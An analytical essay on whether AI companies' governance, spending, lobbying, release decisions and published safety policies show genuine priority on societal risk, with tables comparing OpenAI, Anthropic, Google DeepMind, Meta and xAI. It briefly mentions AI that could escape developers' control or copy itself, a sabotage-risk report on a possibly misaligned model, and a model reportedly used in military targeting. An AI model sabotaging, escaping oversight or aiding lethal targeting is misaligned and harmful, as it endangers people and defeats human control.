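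Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can delay a model for safety, as he says Meta did in 2026, or reverse that decision without asking other shareholders. Meta has never claimed that it exists to reduce the danger of AI, so it has less of a mission to drift from.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Listed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them | No |
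| Anthropic | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders control the vote for the rest | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes | Yes, through Alphabet |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Yes |

Anthropic's founders now control most shareholder votes, much as Zuckerberg controls Meta, although there are seven of them and the trust chooses most of the board. Both arrangements are only as good as the judgement of the people they protect. Karnofsky would not base trust in any company on its governance, and OpenAI's history supports him. A strong legal structure failed to bind the company in 2023, and two attorneys general did more than the board to keep the nonprofit in control in 2025. Governance is still worth having because it can help careful people already in charge resist investors.

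### Does caution pay for itself in talent?

The best reply to the claim that AI companies drift from their good intentions is the argument Karnofsky made to 80,000 Hours. He said caution attracts able staff, who make up for part of the competitive disadvantage it creates. If he is right, competition for staff counteracts some of the pressure to be less cautious that comes from competing for customers.

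Anthropic's recruitment record is encouraging. Leike moved there from OpenAI in 2024, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, although Schulman left within months. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its recent hires, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. But Google DeepMind had kept 78 per cent without a comparable reputation for putting safety first. Anthropic's shares were also rising quickly in value, which gave people a good reason to join and stay whatever they thought about risk.

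The advantage in recruiting is fairly recent and may not last. According to *What just happened?*, the two DeepMind teams that took AGI most seriously around 2018, one of them devoted to safety, both had trouble recruiting. Karnofsky expects rivals to recruit more easily if Anthropic slows down, so Anthropic may hold its advantage only while it keeps up with them, which gives it another reason to race.

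Employees can also see how a company makes decisions, while recruits have to judge it from outside, so resignations are better evidence than applications that a company has drifted from its good intentions, provided people are free to explain why they left. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those terms.

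Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and was first author of the Constitutional Classifiers paper, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and said he had seen this in himself as well as in the company. He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular failure. In September another researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which meant giving it up. That makes it likely that he believes what he says, but it does not show how many of his former colleagues agree with him. Those with the most to lose by leaving are the least likely to say that they agree.

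## Which actions show what a company puts first?

Jacob Coxon's warning about AI was easier to believe because he gave up shares when he left Anthropic. Similarly, a company's claim to care about societal risk is easier to believe when the company gives up money to act on it. Even a company that is indifferent to the risk has good reason to say it cares, but it has much less reason to lose money over it.

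Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* uses countries in a dispute to explain the logic. Weak states have a reason to pretend they are strong, so talk proves little. Sanctions are better evidence because they also hurt the country that imposes them, and only a country that cares about the issue will accept that damage.

An AI company's action is evidence of its priorities to the extent that a company indifferent to societal risk would not have done the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model costs a company $300 million in sales but brings in $100 million through good publicity. An indifferent company would not delay. If the publicity were worth $350 million, even an indifferent company would delay, so outsiders could learn nothing about the company's priorities from the delay.

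Most actions are some evidence of what a company puts first, but not proof. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be serious about risk or indifferent to it. If 60 per cent of serious companies would take a certain action and only 20 per cent of indifferent ones would, seeing the company take it should raise the outsider's estimate that it is serious from 50 to 75 per cent. If half of indifferent companies would take it, the estimate should rise only to about 55 per cent.

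Outsiders can ask three questions about any action a company takes. How much did the company give up, relative to its size? Did the action also help its sales or reputation? Could the company quietly reverse it later?

The answer to the last question depends on when the cost falls. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international politics, distinguishes costs that are incurred at once and cannot be recovered, costs incurred only if someone breaks their word, costs that continue over time, and costs incurred now that can be partly earned back. A company that scraps a finished model bears the cost at once. One that signs a contract with a penalty clause bears a cost if it breaks its promise, whereas a pledge on its own website usually carries no penalty. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and warns that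 signals can confuse some audiences and that openness can conflict with security.

### Staff and computing power

Engineers and chips that a company gives to safety cannot train its next model or serve its customers, so the share it gives to safety directly measures its safety tax. Outsiders have to estimate that share from surveys, research papers and announcements because companies rarely publish it.

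For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe their work and estimate their size. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the survey. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety such as blocking jailbreaks. OpenAI named two leaders and eight teams or projects, and Anthropic and Meta listed teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. The institute did not ask about computing power. It found no evidence that xAI, which did not return the survey, had a meaningful safety team.

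A company would give strong evidence that it puts safety first if it published the share of its research computing used for safety, let an outside auditor check the figure, and kept the share steady when a product launch made chips scarce. OpenAI came closest when it promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, but it dissolved the team ten months later. A promised share is therefore weak evidence until the company delivers it.

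Headcounts can mislead even when they are accurate. If a company doubles its safety team from 50 to 100 while growing from 500 employees to 2,000, the share working on safety falls from 10 to 5 per cent. The word "safety" can also cover different kinds of work. The institute asked companies to separate product safety from research on future dangers, because product safety often pays for itself. A company that sells a chatbot needs people to stop it from insulting customers, whether or not its managers worry about human extinction.

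Safety spending is weaker evidence of a company's priorities when the money comes from outside the company's own budget. In its survey answers, OpenAI pointed to the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment to curing disease and to "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be spent within a year. The sum is large, and some of it will support independent testing, but the foundation is spending its own wealth, which does not take chips or researchers away from OpenAI's next model. Anthropic's decision in November to move dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety is better evidence, because the capabilities teams lost them. It would be better still if Anthropic had said what share of its engineers moved.

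### Delayed and restricted releases

A company that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and may lose customers permanently. Release dates and access rules are public, but outsiders usually have to take the company's word for why it held the model back.

The clearest early case is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot. It had a version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it until the following March. A CSET report treated the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic had avoided adding to the rush that ChatGPT set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and *The New York Times* later reported that Altman had complained to her about how it compared the two companies. ChatGPT became a household name during the delay, and Anthropic could not get that chance back. Few people had heard of Anthropic,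 so it gained little publicity by waiting. A sceptic could still reply that a small start-up may not have been ready to serve millions of users.

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld a much more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public. The Future of Life Institute reports that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic waited until June to sell everyone a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5.

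Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting to sell Mythos Preview widely, but it also benefited. Describing a product as too powerful to sell is good advertising, and some chosen users had access anyway, reportedly including the US National Security Agency. Anthropic might also have faced lawsuits and new laws if criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks. A prudent company that didn't care about societal risk might therefore have made the same decision. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic takes misuse seriously, but weaker evidence that it would accept a loss with no commercial benefit.

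Meta's delay of a Muse model is harder to judge. Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety, but that explanation also helped his case against a joint slowdown. Companies also delay models that aren't good enough. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta postponed its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 because engineers were struggling to improve it. To make the safety explanation convincing, Meta would have to show what its tests found, what it changed and how the results differed afterwards.

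Restricting public access to a model also does little about AI that speeds up AI research or escapes its developers' control, because the company's own staff can still use the model. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their safety checks only after broad deployment inside the company.

Delays ordered by a government don't show what a company puts first. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and later put similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. The pauses after the incidents of summer 2026 are ambiguous, since an embarrassed company has reasons to pause besides concern about societal risk.

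### Contracts refused

When a company turns down a customer, outsiders can often estimate from contract announcements how much money it lost. Court filings and old copies of its usage policies can then show whether the company kept to its position.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use at high levels of national security. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He wanted to keep the restrictions against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that current models were too unreliable to replace human judgement in using weapons.

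A week later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, claiming that the government was illegally punishing it for protected speech.

The lost contract was small for a company whose annual revenue would soon reach tens of billions of dollars. The label was a more serious threat because it could frighten other customers who work with the military. Anthropic probably gained some public goodwill. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal two days after Amodei's refusal, and the backlash led OpenAI to add language against intentional domestic surveillance. But Anthropic's refusal is still one of the strongest signals any frontier company has sent, because no company would defy the Pentagon merely for publicity and everybody would have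 noticed if Anthropic had later given in.

The refusal shows that Anthropic is willing to lose an important customer to keep limits on how people use its models. Those limits matter for societal risk because mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would help a small group dominate everyone else, which is close to Karnofsky's greatest fear. The dispute is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop training a model it thought was too dangerous.

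Anthropic also does military work. On 28 February, during the US campaign against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. *The Washington Post* suggested that Claude, which Palantir had helped build into a military targeting system, may have played a part. Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied this by June. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

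That criticism exposes a weakness in such red lines. Anthropic fought to keep a person in charge of each strike, but a person who approves targets quickly, on a machine's advice, can still make terrible mistakes. A company also cannot tell whether a customer respects its red lines unless it can see how the customer uses its model.

Google's history shows that a company's refusal may not last. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a drone-footage analysis contract worth less than $10 million and promised not to build weapons. It deleted the promise from its AI principles in February 2025, and by May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, despite a protest letter from about 600 employees. OpenAI and Meta also used to forbid military uses and now seek them. xAI has sought defence work from the start, and its public statements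 emphasise what Grok can do for soldiers more than any limits.

Anthropic says it has also given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that is more than the Pentagon contract was worth. But cutting them off denies advanced AI to possible competitors and fits the company's argument that democracies should stay ahead, so it is less clearly a sacrifice for safety.

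### Outside testers and whistleblowers

A company that lets independent testers look for faults takes a risk, because they may find some and say so. Companies usually name these testers in the documents they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute compared these documents and the survey answers for the leading models available by early June 2026, and scored each company's whistleblower policy on 29 points.

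| Company | Outside testers named | What the testers could use | Whistleblower policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with the model's reasoning visible for some tests | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | A version with safety filters off | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | A version without filters or training to refuse | 5.4 |
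| Meta | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | A version without filters or training to refuse | 4.7 |
| xAI | None named | Not stated | 1.0 |

Testers learn most from a version of a model that does not refuse requests, so on this evidence OpenAI was more open to them than Anthropic, even though OpenAI has a weaker reputation for caution. The longest outside tests before release at OpenAI and Google each lasted between two and three weeks.

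The number of testers matters less than their independence. Meta's list includes Scale AI, in which Meta owns a large stake and whose former chief executive now runs Meta's AI work. Google pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on the results. OpenAI gives its testers free use of its models for the tests, and they need its approval to publish anything about a model's pre-release version. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its own safety documents. METR has said that OpenAI's review of one METR report did not change the report's conclusions, which is reassuring in that case, but OpenAI could still have objected.

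None of the nine companies in the index reported having independent experts check its internal safety tests. An outside group can run its own experiments and still be unable to tell whether the company ran its tests properly or left out bad results. A company would send a much stronger signal by giving an outside tester weeks of full access, the right to publish without permission and the power to delay a release. It would be unlikely to offer that unless it was willing to hear bad news and act on it.

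Whistleblowers can reveal problems that testers don't see. Anthropic scored highest overall, partly because its whistleblowing policy covers violations of its safety framework and attempts to mislead regulators or outside evaluators. OpenAI's policy was weaker on misleading statements but better on deadlines for telling employees what happened to their reports. Anthropic says none of its agreements with staff could deter them from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI says its confidentiality clauses may limit some public disclosures but never limit reports to regulators. No company promised to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation ended.

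Those scores are for written policies, and a company with a hostile culture can write a good one. Meta's policy scored 4.7, yet Meta has used arbitration to stop a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir. She could be fined $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination, and outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. The index found no recent public case of retaliation at Anthropic. That could mean employees feel safe, or that those with valuable shares stay quiet. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay and rewards for staying lead some people at AI companies to leave later than they think they should.

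The law has also made some of these policies weaker evidence of a company's priorities. California now requires large AI developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks, and forbids retaliation against those who go to the authorities. A company that does this today may only be obeying the law. Protections that exceed the law's requirements or predate them are better evidence.

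### Lobbying over safety laws

A safety law binds competitors too, so a company that wants to be careful but fears being undercut should welcome one. If it fights the law, it can't as easily blame competition for its own lack of caution.

A company may oppose a safety bill for reasons other than profit. The bill may be badly written, fail to cover foreign competitors, or burden companies without making anyone safer. Opposition to one bill therefore proves little about what a company puts first. The evidence is much stronger if the company opposes every serious bill and offers no alternative of similar strength. Support for a bill is weaker evidence than opposition, because a company loses little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does.

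Outsiders can read public letters, testimony, trade association filings and federal lobbying reports, but the best evidence often comes from documents that a company did not expect the public to see. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license powerful AI models. *TIME* then obtained papers showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, arguing that general models such as GPT-4 should not automatically face the Act's strict rules. Google and Meta sought similar changes. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be "disastrous".

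The table gives the companies' positions on the main American measures, mostly as the Future of Life Institute records them. Pre-emption is when a federal law overrides state laws.

| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Federal pre-emption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | No position recorded before signing | Endorsed | Opposed |
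| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | No position recorded before signing | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Favoured federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through several groups | Trade group opposed | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

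SB 1047 was the hardest test because it would have restricted the companies most. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them. Anthropic did not support the original version. It asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before a disaster, among other changes, and they accepted several of its requests in August 2024. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

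Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill and then gave it half-hearted support. Anthropic can fairly reply that it made the bill more workable instead of opposing it, as most of its competitors did. But its support for the amended bill shows only that it would accept rules it found tolerable, whereas support for the original would have shown that it was willing to accept strict rules it had not written.

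OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI still opposed it after the August changes, which is more revealing than an objection to the first draft would have been. It said such rules would hinder innovation and that safety should be a federal matter. Musk endorsed the amended bill even though it would have applied to his company, xAI. This is a point in his favour, but he was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, and xAI has taken no public position on any of the later measures in the table. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

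SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, was much milder. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed it. Since Anthropic had already published a framework, the law required little new from it and imposed the same duty on its less open competitors. But supporting state rules did hurt Anthropic politically. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, publicly accused the company of using fear to shape regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI took no position on SB 53, but wrote to Newsom urging him to let companies comply with federal or international rules instead of California's extra requirements. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill.

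New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of why timing matters. Meta opposed it through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which let it resist the bill without putting its own name first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after winning changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it only then, when they risked little by doing so because the law was certain to take effect and required little that California's did not.

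In January 2026 OpenAI merged its California ballot proposal on children's use of chatbots with a rival one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Supporting a child-safety measure is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs catastrophic risk. A company should also get less credit for endorsing a rule whose text it negotiated than for endorsing one written by others.

Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in 2026, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether the company had followed its safety framework, and the company would have to publish a version of the report. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while the CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it.

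OpenAI objected to third-party evaluations in SB 1047, so its support for yearly audits is a real change in position. The new bill is narrower, and an audit of whether a company follows its own framework is only as demanding as the framework. But OpenAI would have to let outsiders inspect documents it now keeps private, so its endorsement is better evidence of its priorities than its welcoming the RAISE Act after it was signed.

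The argument over federal pre-emption is about both who should write AI rules and whether there should be any. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without putting a national safety law in their place. Amodei opposed this, arguing that states should keep the power to set safety and transparency standards. OpenAI and Meta supported pre-emption in general, warning that conflicting state laws would slow innovation, and Google also asked for federal leadership. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

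Companies reasonably argue that 50 sets of state rules would be wasteful, and Anthropic agrees that federal rules would be better. A company reveals its priorities by what it will accept until federal rules exist. Anthropic has supported state laws, while OpenAI spent 2025 asking states to hold back. OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's position by endorsing the Illinois bill, which it presents as a step towards a common national baseline.

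Lobbying can reduce risk as well as protect profits. 80,000 Hours had the impression that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety. But a company can privately weaken a law and then take credit for it, so its requests for amendments deserve more attention than its press releases.

### Money in elections

Lobbying reports cover only part of what the industry spends on politics. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have since given $25 million to one political group.

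That group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces its methods to the cryptocurrency industry, which built a large fund in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and says its network raised $125 million by the end of that year, although its main committee reported only $50.3 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns part of OpenAI, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. By June 2026, money connected with their firm had reached $100 million, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

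Leading the Future wants a single national approach to AI. The Future of Life Institute reports that the group also aims to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and legal liability. OpenAI says it does not fund any super PAC, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, reportedly helped conceive the group. Brockman helps run OpenAI, and he was paying to defeat supporters of safety rules in the same year that the company endorsed such a rule. Outsiders should not treat his money as OpenAI's own, but OpenAI would have to explain the difference if it wanted people to believe its endorsement.

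In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through two super PACs of its own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

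| Source of the money | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | About $100 million by June 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | About $40 million | Public First Action |
| Meta | $65 million planned | Two super PACs for state elections |

Anthropic's $40 million in donations is a large sum in politics, but the company earns that much in about four hours at its late 2026 rate. The donations also improve its reputation and could produce laws that suit it, as the MisAnthropic Statement alleges. They are still better evidence of its priorities than a press release, because Anthropic has spent the money and the recipients want rules that would bind it too, but they are much weaker evidence than a large loss of revenue would be.

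The two networks spent most heavily on Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept's analysis of official records, reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Think Big, a committee funded mainly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News. He lost in June. Whatever the donors thought of him personally, other legislators could see that writing an AI safety law might draw similar spending against them.

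Voters would have had trouble learning this from the advertisements, which mostly discussed other subjects. In a Montana primary, a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for the opponent of Al Olszewski, who lost by 30 points. The Los Angeles Times describes the networks' advertisements as so generic that AI might have written them. Outsiders need the spending records, which also have gaps. Both sides have received money from donors they need not name, and Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group claims that this broke disclosure rules.

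The donors became more cautious as the election approached, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes to a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still held $34 million. In November the groups' largest general election bet lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, the rival network, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future can still spend its remaining money on the next Congress, which will decide whether Amodei's proposed waiting period and any federal override of state laws go ahead.

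## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

The best evidence about a safety promise comes from the time when keeping it required the company to do something it would rather have avoided. Until then, the company gives up nothing by making the promise, whereas a political donation costs it money on the day it pays.

Outsiders can check some promises much more easily than others. If a company promises to reach a number by a certain date, anyone with the figures can see whether it did. A promise to follow a procedure, such as pausing training until certain protections are ready, is harder to check because the company usually decides whether the conditions have arisen. A promise that states only an intention, such as giving priority to research on societal risks, is very weak evidence because almost anything a company does is consistent with it.

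### What the companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect the weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

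In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept its promises by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta and Amazon each scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did best at marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92 per cent. Half of them passed automatically because they make no models that generate sound or images, but the other half still averaged 84 per cent. They did worst at protecting model weights, where eleven companies,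 including Meta, scored zero. The individual scores for this commitment average 17 per cent, as the paper's summary states, although its results section gives 23.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, but the company may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published some details. A high score does not show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, for example, but companies selling a product would have done that anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against it. They attribute much of this uncertainty to the commitments, which were often vague and came with no monitoring system.

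According to the law firm Freshfields, companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting out the level of risk they considered intolerable. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

Many of the twenty companies that eventually signed missed the deadline. A month after the French summit, METR counted only twelve with published policies. By December 2025, according to METR, IBM had still only summarised its existing practices. xAI met the deadline with a draft and promised to revise it within three months, but took six.

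Every signatory promised not to develop or deploy, which is a pause commitment. That promise is much harder to check than the deadline, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can raise them to avoid breaking it.

### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence within four years. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

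The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received the computing power it was promised. Quartz's account of the same report adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its budget never came close to 20 per cent. These sources are anonymous, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said under his own name that the company had failed to give the team enough resources or enough say over its work (Palazzolo, *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*). OpenAI then folded the team into its other research (Goldman, 2024).

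The promise covered a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total had grown tenfold over four years, the promised amount would have fallen from 20 per cent of it to 2 per cent. OpenAI also gave no schedule. If it had provided the computing power evenly over four years, the team would have received only about 4 per cent of the 2023 total by the time it closed, ten months later. Failing to reach 20 per cent by then therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It is much stronger evidence that OpenAI turned down the team's requests and then closed it.

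OpenAI did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment. Altman thanked Leike publicly and agreed that the company had more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. But the original promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, while the new one could include work such as making a chatbot more polite. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept either promise.

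### Google's late safety reports

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without one. About three weeks later it published a short document, which outside experts criticised for leaving out important details about safety testing. Google later added more information. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

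Google said that it was keeping its promises, that the March release was experimental, and that it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. The companies had not set a deadline for these reports, so Google could defend its position based on the wording of the promises. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model, and the public could already use this one. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, the promise doesn't constrain it much.

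OpenAI similarly released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, arguing that it was not a frontier model. The study by Wang and colleagues stopped at the end of 2024, so neither episode affected the companies' scores.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained the most important promise of this kind. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements.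 It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported several lapses. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so the results might have understated the model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that its policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed little risk. Nobody outside the company could have discovered most of them, so admitting them counts in its favour. But it also relaxed two of the requirements it had missed, and later relaxed others.

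| Date | What Anthropic relaxed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The maximum interval between full tests went from three months to six | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | It dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
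| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause whatever its rivals did | If careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace |

Each reason is plausible. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a lone terrorist with the resources to steal a model's weights and run them would probably have an easier way to do harm, which supports the change to the security rule. The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic first applied its level 3 protections in May 2025, eight days after it narrowed what they had to protect against and less than two months after it dropped the promise to define the next level first. It would be easier to believe that these requirements were mistaken if Anthropic had said so a year earlier.

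The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show that it had identified and addressed the main dangers from a misaligned model. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it was not trying to avoid that task.

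Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world might become less safe, because the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

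Anthropic's announcement also gave another reason, which is that one company alone might not be able to build some of the protections the old policy called for at higher levels. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation that found that stopping the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from the security services. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose. That is a fair point, since outsiders would have found a rewritten definition harder to notice than a dropped promise.

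Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

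Neither of the promises to delay is likely to apply often. The first requires clear evidence that nobody is about to catch up with Anthropic, which it will seldom have because its closest rivals are usually only a few months ahead or behind. The second requires strong evidence that every leading competitor is being careful, so one secretive or careless company would keep it from applying. The second promise still fits what a company should do in an assurance game, where each side is willing to be careful if it can see that the others are.

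Anthropic also made some new promises that outsiders can check more easily. It will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade itself on them, and hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed its own procedures. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic calls the public goals "nonbinding", and one of the first two it reported achieving was to launch some security research projects, which is much easier than completing them. The new promises are also easier to keep than the one they replaced, which would have been very hard to keep.

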